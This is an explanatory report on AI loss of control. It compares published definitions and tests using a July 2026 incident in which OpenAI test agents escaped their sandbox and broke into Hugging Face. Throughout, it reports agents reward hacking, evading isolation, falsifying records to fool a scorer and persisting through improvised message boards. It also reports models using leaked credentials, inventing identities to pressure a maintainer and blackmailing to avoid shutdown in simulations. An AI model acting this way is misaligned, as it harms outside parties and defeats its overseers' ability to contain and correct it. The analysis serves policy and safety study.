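# AI loss of control: how near it is, and how to tell it from an ordinary security failure

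## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Definitions differ on how severe and how lasting the loss must be. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) traces the worry to the mid-2000s, when it concerned hypothetical future machines. For years people argued about it mainly through forecasts and thought experiments, but since July 2026 they have also had an actual event to argue about. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing AI agents for hacking skill when, without any person telling them to, the agents got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and of one other service.

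*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers called the Hugging Face incident the first real-world case of a loss-of-control scenario. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) used the phrase "warning shot". Security professionals tended to see a more familiar kind of failure. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Horatau (2026) described a major operational failure that most mid-size organisations would recognise, and the security company Bitdefender blamed OpenAI rather than its models. The computer scientist and author Newport, in *Did OpenAI’s New Model Go Rogue*, blamed "sloppiness" and denied that any agent had gone rogue.

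Part of the dispute is over the word "rogue". In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said the agent had not gone rogue, because OpenAI had given it a task and it had cheated at it. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, hardly disagreed about what happened. He said in the same article that "rogue" fits if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it means the model had malicious goals of its own.

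The dispute is about what kind of event the July incident was and how soon governments and companies should act on the wider risk. These questions need separate answers because neither answer follows from the other, though many people treat "loss of control" as a call for urgent action and "poor security" as a call for calm. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, the security expert Schneier (2026) called the incident a major security failure, held that the behaviour behind it is common to modern models, and judged kill switches and research pauses futile. Someone else could blame the incident entirely on a badly built network and still want governments to prepare now.

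### The vocabulary

An AI agent is an AI model with tools and permission to take many steps towards a task on its own. Asked to sort out a customer's complaint, an agent might look up the order, write to the courier and issue a refund, with nobody approving each step. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* points out that the same instruction could lead an agent to open restricted records, if that were the most efficient route. Strictly, an agent consists of a model, which produces text such as a plan or a piece of code, and a control program called the harness, which feeds the model its prompts and carries out the steps. Newport argues that a model alone cannot break into anything, so whoever builds the harness and connects it to other machines is responsible for what follows.

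Developers run evaluations to learn what a model can do or tends to do, and they often switch off some safeguards for these tests. In its technical report on the July tests, OpenAI says it did this because the results would not otherwise have reflected the models' true capabilities. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), some critics argued that people who had turned off safeguards should not have been so surprised.

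A sandbox is a computing environment that its builders intend to seal off from other systems and the internet. Sandboxes are seldom completely cut off. OpenAI's had a link to an internal service for downloading software, and Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineering contractor at OpenAI, told Booth that this link alone meant the environment was not truly sealed. Khlaaf contrasted it with nuclear plants, which often physically disconnect their systems from the internet. Containment is the broader aim of limiting what an AI system can reach, whatever it tries to do.

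Misuse is harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to carry out. A swindler misuses a chatbot, for example, by having it write convincing fake letters from a bank. AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such crimes, including scams, fraud and blackmail, as well documented.

Misalignment means that a model acts against what its developers or users intended, without an outside attacker making it do so. If a man asks an agent to free up space on his laptop and it deletes the family photographs, it has done what he said but not what he wanted. Much of the argument about the July incident is about this difference. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, wrote that the model did exactly what it was told, in ways nobody had anticipated. She meant this as a lesson about monitoring and containing agents. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*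 responds to the same observation by arguing that misalignment was always going to work this way. Its example is the paperclip maximizer, an old thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible converts the whole world into them. That AI also follows its orders, so a model can do exactly what it was told and still be misaligned, though its obedience does affect how alarming the misalignment is. The Cambridge professor Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, that the graver worry is a model that pretends to pursue its assigned goal while pursuing another, and that the July incident showed no sign of this.

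The July incident did show reward hacking, a form of misalignment in which a system gets a good score by a route the task's designers did not intend. In WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, a guest compared the agents to a pupil who breaks into the teacher's house to steal the answer key. OpenAI describes an earlier case from about a decade ago, in which an agent playing a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets because they earned points and never finished the course. This caused little concern because the agent could not reach anything outside the game.

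Chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. It may not show everything behind an act, and a model can write reasoning to fit an answer it reached another way. Still, it gives investigators a kind of evidence they rarely get from a human intruder. During the July break-in, one agent wrote that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed that doubt against the goal of finding a solution.

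### What ordinary security assumes

Computer security has a model of failure that is older than any of these terms. Lin and colleagues break it into three elements: an asset worth protecting, an adversary who means to harm or exploit it, and a vulnerability, which is a weakness the adversary can use. In a burglary, these are the jewellery, the burglar and the window with the broken latch. The remedy follows from the model, since mending the latch gives the owner back control of the house.

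Lin and colleagues distinguish security from safety by whether an adversary intends the harm, and they illustrate this with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble the message by accident. To detect this, Alice attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the text, and Bob repeats the calculation on what he receives. If the numbers differ, something went wrong on the way. A checksum is useless against Eve, who alters the message on purpose and can calculate a new checksum to match. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob.

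A security failure is a breakdown of the measures that protect computer systems. It usually ends with a repair, and it can do so even when a program has escaped its author's control. In 1988 a Cornell graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a self-copying program, or worm, to gauge the size of the network that became the internet. A bug made it spread so fast that it stalled some 6,000 machines, about a tenth of those connected, and Morris realised he could not stop it. FAI's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), from a Washington think tank, describes how administrators who mostly did not know one another took the program apart overnight, and how the shock led to the first standing emergency response team. The worm was out of Morris's control, but it could do only what he had written into it, so once the administrators understood the code, they knew what it would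 do next.

AI agents fit this picture in some ways but not others. The adversaries that Lin and colleagues list are all people or organisations (hackers, criminals, states and malicious insiders), and the model is listed as an asset. At OpenAI in July, the model itself found the weaknesses, with no outside attacker. Repairs are also less final. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company always tries to patch the holes through which models leave their sandboxes, but that nobody can patch everything a creative AI might do. OpenAI did get its system back, though, and Nolan notes that it could still identify the model responsible and control access to it. For Hugging Face, the picture fit completely, because it had assets, flaws and an intruder, and it called the police.

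Designers of modern sandboxes, such as those inside web browsers, assume that someone will eventually get out, so they build further barriers and alarms behind the first. Horatau would say that these designers already expect a resourceful intruder, and that it makes little difference to the design whether the intruder is a person or a program.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) separates safety from security by scope rather than intent. It treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and their foreseeable misuse, and security as the enforcement of boundaries, often around a single component. By this definition, the paper finds that the safety frameworks of leading AI companies, and the laws built on them, look far more like security. Britain similarly renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. The July escape from OpenAI's sandbox was a safety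 failure if classified by intent, since nobody meant harm, but it began as a security failure if classified by scope, since a boundary failed.

### Why the label matters

The dispute matters because who investigates depends on what people think has happened. After a break-in by AI agents, a network investigator looks for the weakness they used, while someone who studies models looks for why they were trying to get in. Hugging Face could see that AI agents had broken in, and went to the police before it knew whose they were. OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, to check its reconstruction of the break-in, and METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, to assess how the models had behaved.

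The remedy changes as well. OpenAI's technical report has one chapter of lessons for security and another for alignment, the work of making models act as people intend. The security work includes stricter isolation and less internet access, while the alignment work includes training models to stop or ask for clarification when a task turns out to be impossible. OpenAI had earlier tried a security repair alone. In early July its staff treated damage that agents had done to an internal service as a security incident, closed the known holes and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day agents had reached the internet again by another route. OpenAI concedes that the wider implications for containment and alignment "were not yet understood". Horatau could fairly answer that a thorough security repair would have held, and the episode doesn't prove otherwise. It does show that the network repair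 left the models' behaviour unchanged.

Legal duties also depend on how an incident is classified, though at present they depend more on the scale of the damage. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to disclose critical safety incidents, but Booth reports that this applies only when an incident threatens to kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or to destroy property worth over $1 billion. The July incident fell below that threshold. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, concluded in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that no current policy on frontier models (the most advanced ones) would have required anyone to alert the public or the government, and made this central to her case for oversight inside AI companies. Lawmakers have also begun to use the disputed term. A bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would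 require companies to be able to turn their systems off quickly in response to threats that include a "loss of control scenario", so somebody would have to decide when one is occurring. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns that policymakers lack a shared understanding of the phrase, and that grouping small failures with grave ones encourages them to overreact to the small ones and prepare too little for the grave ones.

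The label can affect whom the public blames. Bitdefender objects to headlines about escaped AI because they draw attention away from the company that failed to isolate its tests. Recorded Future adds that an organisation remains accountable for an action even when its AI agent chose it. A company can also benefit financially from the wording. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told ABC News that investors hear OpenAI's stories about dangerous models as stories about powerful ones. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls it ridiculous to dismiss the whole affair as marketing. The police report and the damage at another company support that view, even if OpenAI had a motive to dramatise what happened.

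The last and broadest consequence concerns what the July break-in implies for other companies and later models. If a badly built test environment explains the break-in, it is evidence about one company's engineering, and a competitor with better containment has little to learn from it. If the models were doing what training had taught them to do, later models may do the same more skilfully. Hobbhahn takes the second view, and asked Booth what to expect of much more powerful models if this one could not be contained. Horatau attributes almost everything that OpenAI presents as a result about the model to the model and its environment together. That is probably right, and it makes the inference harder for both sides, because nobody can tell from the break-in alone how much of the behaviour would persist in a better environment.

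### Two positions on timing

One camp holds that uncontrollable AI does not yet exist and is too unusual a problem to be the top priority in AI governance. Its members would first address present harms, such as fraud and weak security, and deal with new failures as they appear.

Many AI safety researchers argue that loss of control needs attention before it occurs. Apollo Research, for instance, wants governments and companies to build up testing, monitoring and emergency response before highly advanced systems are widely used.

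Neither camp can yet cite an agreed measurement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, notes that there is little evidence on how to gauge how serious or widespread emerging risks are, or how soon they might arrive.

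## Choosing a definition of loss of control

Whether loss of control has already occurred depends largely on the definition. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups complained to US senators that AI companies had not been fully open about "loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". Two months earlier, an international group of more than 100 contributors had published the judgement that AI systems were still not capable enough for loss of control to happen. Both statements can be true, because the campaigners were writing about models that escape human oversight and break into computers, while the international group meant a situation in which people have no clear way to regain control.

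To compare the definitions, suppose an AI agent escapes a sandbox, breaks into one outside company and copies some of its files. The developer shuts the agent down within two weeks of the escape. Nobody is hurt, and the damage comes to $10 million.

### Five wordings

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" only for scenarios in which nobody controls one or more AI systems and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". It distinguishes these scenarios from current cases of unintended AI behaviour. The previous edition, from January 2025, instead used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that the older phrase left it unclear whether a scenario would count if recovery were possible but very costly. The 2026 definition includes such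 scenarios.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) keeps the older phrase. It defines loss of control as a situation in which advanced AI systems "operate outside of human control, with no clear path to regaining control". The 2025 edition gave artificial general intelligence (roughly, a machine that can do most intellectual work as well as people) as an example of such a system, but the 2026 edition dropped the example.

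The EU's wording is looser. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This could mean losing any one of these abilities or losing all three. Stix and colleagues assume the first reading, under which a model that nobody can reliably direct counts as a loss of control even if people can still shut it down.

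In a 2025 report on preparing for AI emergencies, RAND, an American research organisation, defines loss of control as situations where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences".

The longest definition is in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would set up a government testing programme for advanced AI. Under this definition, loss of control occurs when an AI system does any one of seven things: acts against its instructions or programming, breaks rules set by its designers or operators, changes its operating rules or safety limits without permission, goes beyond its intended scope, pursues unintended goals, undermines oversight or shutdown, or behaves in some other unpredictable way that harms humanity.

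### Where the definitions part

None of the five definitions strictly requires that people can never regain control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that regaining control be either impossible or extremely costly, and the Singapore Consensus requires only that there be no clear path to doing so. The EU code, RAND and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill do not mention recovery. The Gladstone Action Plan, a 2024 report that Stix and colleagues also quote, comes closest to requiring permanent loss, with an AI system that "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact".

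A condition about recovery is also hard to apply during an incident. On the third day of the invented case, the developer may have no idea how to stop the agent, so there is no clear path to regaining control. By the fourteenth day there obviously was one. An official who has to decide whether to declare an emergency before the outcome is known can only guess whether the condition is met.

Catastrophic harm is a separate condition from difficulty of recovery, though people often confuse the two. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, saying that it limits the term to catastrophic and existential risks. Strictly, that definition is about difficulty of recovery and contains no measure of harm. An agent that ran on thousands of machines and could never be removed would meet it even if it did little there. Experts who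 met in Shanghai in 2025 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety did include harm in their definition, in which uncontrolled systems pose "catastrophic and existential risks". RAND's definition uses the weaker phrase "potentially catastrophic", which leaves room for disagreement about what might have happened. If the agent in the invented case had broken into a hospital network and copied only a harmless file, some people would call the consequences potentially catastrophic and others trivial.

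None of the five definitions requires superhuman ability, although many people associate loss of control with machines cleverer than humans. Stix and colleagues found that some researchers do include superhuman ability in their accounts, and that others refer explicitly to superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, by contrast, requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". It makes sense to leave superhuman ability out, because even a program with practically no intelligence can escape control, as happened in 1988 when the Morris worm's author could not stop it.

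The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does expect that an AI system would need much greater abilities than those of its time for loss of control to occur, such as evading oversight, carrying out long plans and blocking attempts to stop it. This forecast can go out of date while the definition stays the same. The report appeared in February 2026, and the contributors to the Singapore Consensus, who relied on it for the same judgement, met in May, so both assessed AI systems before the July break-in. The definition still holds, but anyone who cites them for the claim that loss of control has not occurred is also relying on a technical assessment that needs checking again.

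Unlike the other definitions, the one in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill includes acting outside the intended scope. This covers an agent that does what it was told in a way nobody wanted, which the bill's first item, about acting against instructions, might miss. But the definition is very broad. Read literally, the first item covers even a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200. A court might narrow the list, since the last item covers an AI system that "otherwise" behaves so as to harm humanity, which suggests that the drafters thought of the first six as harmful too. The bill uses the definition mainly to specify what officials should measure in tests, where the breadth matters much less than it would if the definition were a basis for fines.

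In other bills, the phrase has more legal effect. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would create federal oversight of the most advanced models, lists "loss of control of such model" as a critical safety incident but does not define it. Harm from a catastrophic risk is a separate item on the same list, so loss of control could presumably count without any harm. Elsewhere the bill covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user, but only where this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reports that the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a loss-of-control event, or after unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The thresholds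 for deaths and damage seem to apply only to unintended conduct.

*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill in September, citing "rogue AI agent swarms". Under the bill's definition, they could say that loss-of-control scenarios had already occurred, while a senator who opposed them could cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* to say that none had.

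### Apollo's three degrees

Stix and colleagues looked for a suitable definition in older industries and did not find one. In aviation, loss of control can mean that an aircraft leaves its intended flight path, and in the car industry it can mean a skid. In cybersecurity it can mean unauthorised access to personal data, which would include every theft of a customer list. So they instead examined how large the disasters that researchers describe are.

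They began with 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies. To count as a scenario, a passage had to explain in some detail how an AI system brings about an outcome. It also had to fit at least one of the four definitions in the EU code, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the 2025 editions of the other two documents. This left 40 scenarios, only 12 of which described the outcome concretely enough to estimate its cost. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the failure of critical infrastructure such as power grids. The remaining four involve a large war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

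The paper places each scenario on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which requires stopping both the AI system and whatever it has already set going. If an AI system releases an engineered virus, switching the system off on the first day keeps it from doing more damage but doesn't stop the virus from spreading.

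Economic cost serves as the measure for both axes. For severity, the reasoning is that disasters which hurt more people more badly tend to cost more. For persistence, it is that harm which takes longer to stop has more time to build up, as in a long blackout. About half the scenarios resembled disasters for which published estimates existed, and for the rest the authors made rough calculations of their own. They then converted dollars into a score from 0 to 100:

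score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

A cost of $1 scores 0, and $550 trillion, the cost of the extinction scenarios, scores 100. The scale is logarithmic, so each tenfold rise in cost adds only about 7 points. The invented case, with $10 million of damage, scores 47, almost half the maximum, even though extinction would cost 55 million times as much.

Stix and colleagues took their threshold for serious events from the Strategic National Risk Assessment, which the US Department of Homeland Security led in 2011. For an event to count as nationally important in that assessment, losses had to reach $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, or $1 billion for cyberattacks on data. Stix and colleagues used the higher figure and adjusted it for inflation to about $1.4 billion, which scores 62.

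The paper distinguishes three degrees of severity. Deviation falls below the threshold for loss of control and covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are fairly easy to contain. Examples are a coding agent that deleted a company's database after being told to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator, which bought something when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can contain with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. In one published scenario of this kind, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports nearly stop working until people manage to pull the systems offline. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded and four are strict. None is a deviation, since each would cost at least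 $30 billion. The paper concludes that "loss of control" should refer only to the two higher degrees.

Stix and colleagues apply this to the EU code as well. Read literally, the code covers the deleted database, because nobody could reliably direct the agent that deleted it. They doubt that the drafters meant this, for two reasons. The first is that no concrete scenario in the literature is so small. That is weak evidence, because people who write about the future of AI naturally describe large disasters, whether or not the term also covers small ones. The second reason is stronger because it comes from the code itself. The code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, and one deleted database doesn't qualify, because a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely through the chain of companies that build on a model.

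The three degrees are useful even to people who reject that conclusion, because they allow someone to call an incident a failure of control without implying that it was close to a catastrophe. Apollo Research describes them as approximate and argues that different legal duties suit each degree. The measurements behind the degrees are less convincing. Apollo had too little information to estimate persistence separately, so it used the same estimate for both axes of its graph, which therefore shows only one measurement. Oddly, Apollo's threshold would also class an agent's $200 million of damage to a power grid as a deviation, although the 2011 standard for infrastructure would count it as an event of national importance.

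The method also leaves out cases where people slowly lose influence as they hand more decisions to AI systems, because the outcome is too uncertain to put a cost on. The paper also acknowledges that control may be lost well before any damage appears, so that nobody can say when that happened. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* considers gradual loss the most likely kind. Its scale describes the state of the controls as well as the harm. At level 5, the highest, control mechanisms are fundamentally compromised and corrective measures do not work.

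### Control as setting and reaching goals

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, think all these definitions describe the loss of control without first defining control. In their own definition, people are in control when they can choose goals that are within reach but would not come about anyway, and can "reliably achieve those goals". That definition has little to do with restraining a machine. Nobody controls the sunrise, which happens whatever anyone does, or a fair lottery, where winning is luck. A farmer who has a good harvest but cannot cook still goes hungry, so power over the fields is not enough to get him what he wants.

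They name four conditions for being in control, and a heated office illustrates most of them. Someone must be able to choose a temperature and change it later. The office needs a working control loop, in which a thermostat senses the temperature, decides whether the room needs heat and switches on the boiler. The boiler must be strong enough for a cold day. They call this requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs the plan. Finally, the goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole. If the caretaker's bonus depends on a low fuel bill, the staff may be cold even though all the equipment works.

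Control in this sense is always relative to a person or group and to a level. A delivery driver who gets lost has lost control of the route, but the company may still deliver nearly all its parcels on time. People can also lose control without any AI system gaining it. For example, if AI-generated fake evidence floods the courts, judges may no longer be able to settle cases reliably. Other examples in the paper are an Air Canada chatbot that offered discounts against company policy, and AI systems that wrongly flagged benefit applicants in the Netherlands for fraud. Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose some control to AI that is far below superhuman level, and that this has long been possible.

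A regulator could hardly use this definition to decide which incidents companies must report. The Air Canada chatbot would qualify, as would any office software that regularly failed at its job. The definition also lets whoever sets a goal decide what counts as achieving it reliably. A developer could aim to keep its agents inside the sandbox nine times out of ten, and then report no loss of control when they escaped one time in ten. Nor does the definition separate AI failures from older problems such as burglary, in which a company fails to achieve its goal of keeping its property.

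The theory is much more useful, however, once an incident is under investigation. In the invented case the agent was loose for up to two weeks, and the other definitions don't distinguish between the possible reasons. The developer's monitoring may have missed the escape for 13 days, after which staff stopped the agent within an hour. That would be a failure of sensing. If staff noticed at once but spent 13 days arguing about what to do, the failure was one of decision, and if they had no means of stopping the agent, it was one of intervention. Each failure needs a different repair. An investigator using the theory must also say whose control was lost. The developer lost control of its test and the other company lost control of its files, but the developer could still shut the agent down, and neither government nor society lost control of anything.

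It can also describe gradual loss, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* largely sets aside to concentrate on systems that actively undermine control. The Singapore Consensus includes people passively giving control away, and adds that some people may deliberately release highly independent agents. It mentions existing projects in which agents earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. Such an agent might be doing just what its creator intended, so a definition based on intended scope would miss it, no matter how hard it became to stop.

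### One incident under every definition

The table applies each definition to the invented case.

| Definition | What decides the case | Loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | The developer regained control at moderate cost | No |
| Singapore Consensus | There was a path to regaining control, though perhaps not a clear one in the first days | No, in hindsight |
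| EU code, read literally | The developer could not reliably direct the agent | Yes |
| EU code, read as a systemic risk | Damage to one company hardly affects the EU market | No |
| RAND | Oversight failed, but the actual harm was small | Only if the break-in could have led to a catastrophe |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The agent went beyond its intended scope | Yes |
| Shanghai statement | The agent posed no catastrophic or existential risk | No |
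| Gladstone Action Plan | Efforts to contain the agent succeeded | No |
| *FRONTIER Act* | The bill does not define the term | Open |
| Stix and colleagues | The damage was far below $1.4 billion | No, a deviation |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Corrective measures worked | Not at level 5 |
| Chin and colleagues | The developer and the other company each failed to achieve a goal | Yes, in part |

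The stricter definitions mostly come from people thinking about disasters, and the looser ones suit people who want to notice trouble early. Both uses are legitimate. Because the same incident can meet some definitions in the table and not others, anyone who says that loss of control has or has not occurred needs to name the definition they are using, and a law that uses the term needs to define it. For a single incident, it is usually more informative to record who lost control of what, for how long, and what it took to regain it, so that readers can apply whichever definition they prefer.

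Recovery matters as much as damage, as a small change to the case shows. Suppose that before the shutdown the agent had copied itself onto machines that nobody could find, and the damage still came to $10 million. Under the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the Singapore Consensus, this would probably count as loss of control, because the copies would be running outside anyone's control with no clear way to stop them. Apollo's calculation would still give a score of 47, which is classed as a deviation, because it uses cost to estimate persistence and the copies have not cost anyone anything yet.

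## Tests that separate loss of control from a security failure

No official body has set a list of tests for telling a loss of control from a security failure. The seven questions below draw on the published definitions and on what investigators chose to examine in 2026. The question about stopping draws on the EU code's wording about directing, modifying or shutting down a model, and those about aims and concealment draw on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Others follow METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside inquiry into the July incident. It covered the agents' instructions, their reasoning, any steps they took to conceal their actions, and whether the exercise itself had encouraged those actions.

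1. Who chose the harmful act: an attacker, an operator or the AI system?
2. Did the system defeat a barrier, or had someone left a path open?
3. What signs did the system have that it was out of bounds, and did it change course?
4. Did its aim go beyond the assigned task?
5. Did it hide from people or resist them?
6. Could people stop it, how fast, and did it stay stopped?
7. Would repairing the environment remove the problem, or would the model do the same elsewhere?

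Outsiders can seldom answer these questions from news reports. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* says that incident reporting relies largely on public data, which leaves out sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought or browser history. Even investigators with full access will have to leave some questions open, so it helps to record how firm each answer is. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, uses four labels. A claim is "confirmed" if named evidence supports it, "assessed" if a named source is interpreting the evidence, "unknown" if nobody has established the answer, and "corrected" if a later statement has changed it.

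### Who acted, and what let it through

To find out who chose the act, an investigator needs every instruction the system received, including any in the material it read along the way. For example, an attacker can plant instructions in an email, and an agent that reads the email may then send out private data without its user noticing. The attacker chose that act, but an investigator who had only a log of the agent's actions could blame the wrong party.

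Popular retellings tend to err in the other direction. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told television audiences that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, got a person online to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots, and falsely claimed to have poor eyesight. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) compares his account with transcripts of the test and calls it "wildly misleading". An investigator has to know which steps the testers suggested before crediting a model with a scheme.

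Instructions can also come from other agents. METR notes that the July agents received requests and assignments from one another and may have taken them for instructions. No person chose the act in that case, so the answer is still "the system", but the system was a group of agents.

Network settings and access records can show whether a model bypassed a barrier or had none in its way. The 2026 incidents differ on this point. OpenAI wrote that its models "circumvented controls" meant to isolate them from the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a misconfiguration that left a partner's test environment connected to the internet. It also mentions a separate test in which UK AI Security Institute staff had deliberately given one of Anthropic's Claude models internet access.

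One answer per incident is too coarse, though, because an agent can use access that was left open and then break through a control that was in place. In a later assessment of four such incidents, Anthropic found that a Claude model that had reached the internet through the misconfiguration then used a security company's leaked credentials to enter that company's database. According to Dubach, Hugging Face's controls refused 84 operations on stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still opened one secret file containing 136 keys.

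An instruction doesn't count as a barrier. Dubach observes that a prompt can instruct a model to stay inside a boundary, whereas a network rule can enforce it. An agent that ignores "use only this server" has disobeyed without defeating a barrier. Security teams are well equipped to determine whether an agent defeated a barrier, but they learn little about control from the answer, since an agent can be out of control even when nothing blocked it.

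### Signs, aims and concealment

Investigators can list everything a model received before each act, so they can largely establish from the record whether it had signs that it was out of bounds. It is much harder to establish how the model interpreted those signs. In its first report, on 30 July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures. It accepted the explanation that Claude regularly gave in its written reasoning, which was that the real targets it attacked were part of a simulation. Anthropic withdrew this explanation after a fuller investigation. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and it now thinks that Claude's written reasoning was biased.

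The other methods also have weaknesses. Investigators can pause a recorded run and question the model, but its answers change with the wording of the question. They can also examine activity inside the network, but the tools for this sometimes produce false explanations. Resampling doesn't depend on the model's own account, and in one case it suggested that a model's decision to break off an attack may have been luck. Anthropic still puts the most trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them.

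Whether the system changed course should count for more than what it detected. A model that misreads the signs but stops when someone corrects it is easier to manage than one that reads them correctly and continues, as METR found many agents doing in July.

It would be alarming if a model pursued an aim beyond its assigned task, but it is easy to read such an aim into the evidence. During a hacking exercise, one Claude model looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. It needed the number to register an email address, and the address to upload a file for the exercise. Without those details, the search could look like a separate aim of getting money. Better evidence of a separate aim would be steps that serve no part of the task, or activity that continues after the task is complete.

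Even with good records, the interpretation can change. Dubach reports that OpenAI initially thought the July agents were seeking solutions to their exercises. METR studied the transcripts and concluded that the agents were mainly seeking information about how the scoring worked. Some agents also risked their own chance of passing to help others, often after other agents had recruited them. The exercise did not call for this, but the help still served the shared effort to cheat.

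A "no" to this question offers only limited reassurance, because agents with a broad goal and real-world access can cause damage without an agenda of their own, as Scientific American points out. Stix and colleagues argue that loss of control could also begin with a "pure malfunction", a fault not caused by misalignment, and that such faults might occur even if researchers completely solved alignment.

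Evidence of concealment includes altered records, false identities and misleading file labels. It matters a good deal whom the system was deceiving. METR found falsified entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of them small and obvious trials. When agents gave a reason for the tampering, it was to fool an automatic scorer, and METR found only rare, weak signs of hiding from people. *'Going rogue'* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a UK AI Security Institute test in which an agent invented online identities to pressure a software project's maintainer into accepting malicious code. That is serious, but the agent was deceiving a stranger rather than the people in charge of it.

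Finding no concealment is weak evidence that none occurred, because successful concealment would go undetected. METR could not rule out subtler tampering. It also had to leave much of the transcript reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, and these often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. Some of the best-known evidence of resistance comes from simulations, including experiments reported by Anthropic in which models blackmailed a user to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic treats such results as early warning signs, distinct from real incidents.

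### Stopping and repair

To judge whether people could stop the system, investigators need to know when it went out of bounds, when someone noticed, what they did and when the activity ended. They should measure the elapsed time from when the system went out of bounds. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with the abilities of AI systems, and that people cannot contain or control what they cannot see.

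Agents can also stop without anyone having brought them under control. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped at the same moment, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Someone who saw only the fall in activity might give the defenders too much credit.

It takes longer to check whether a system stays stopped. Shutting down one run of an agent achieves much less if it has left notes for the next. The July agents communicated through message boards they had improvised inside OpenAI's internal software service. OpenAI's repair on 6 July wiped the board they were using, but about two days later new agents had built others. After the period METR examined, another group rediscovered the main board and adopted a method that earlier agents had left there.

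Researchers can test whether a security fix would be enough by putting the same model in another environment and counting how often it repeats the behaviour. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, but also that Claude should behave well when isolation fails. These views are compatible because the first is about what made the harm possible and the second is about how the model behaved once it was possible.

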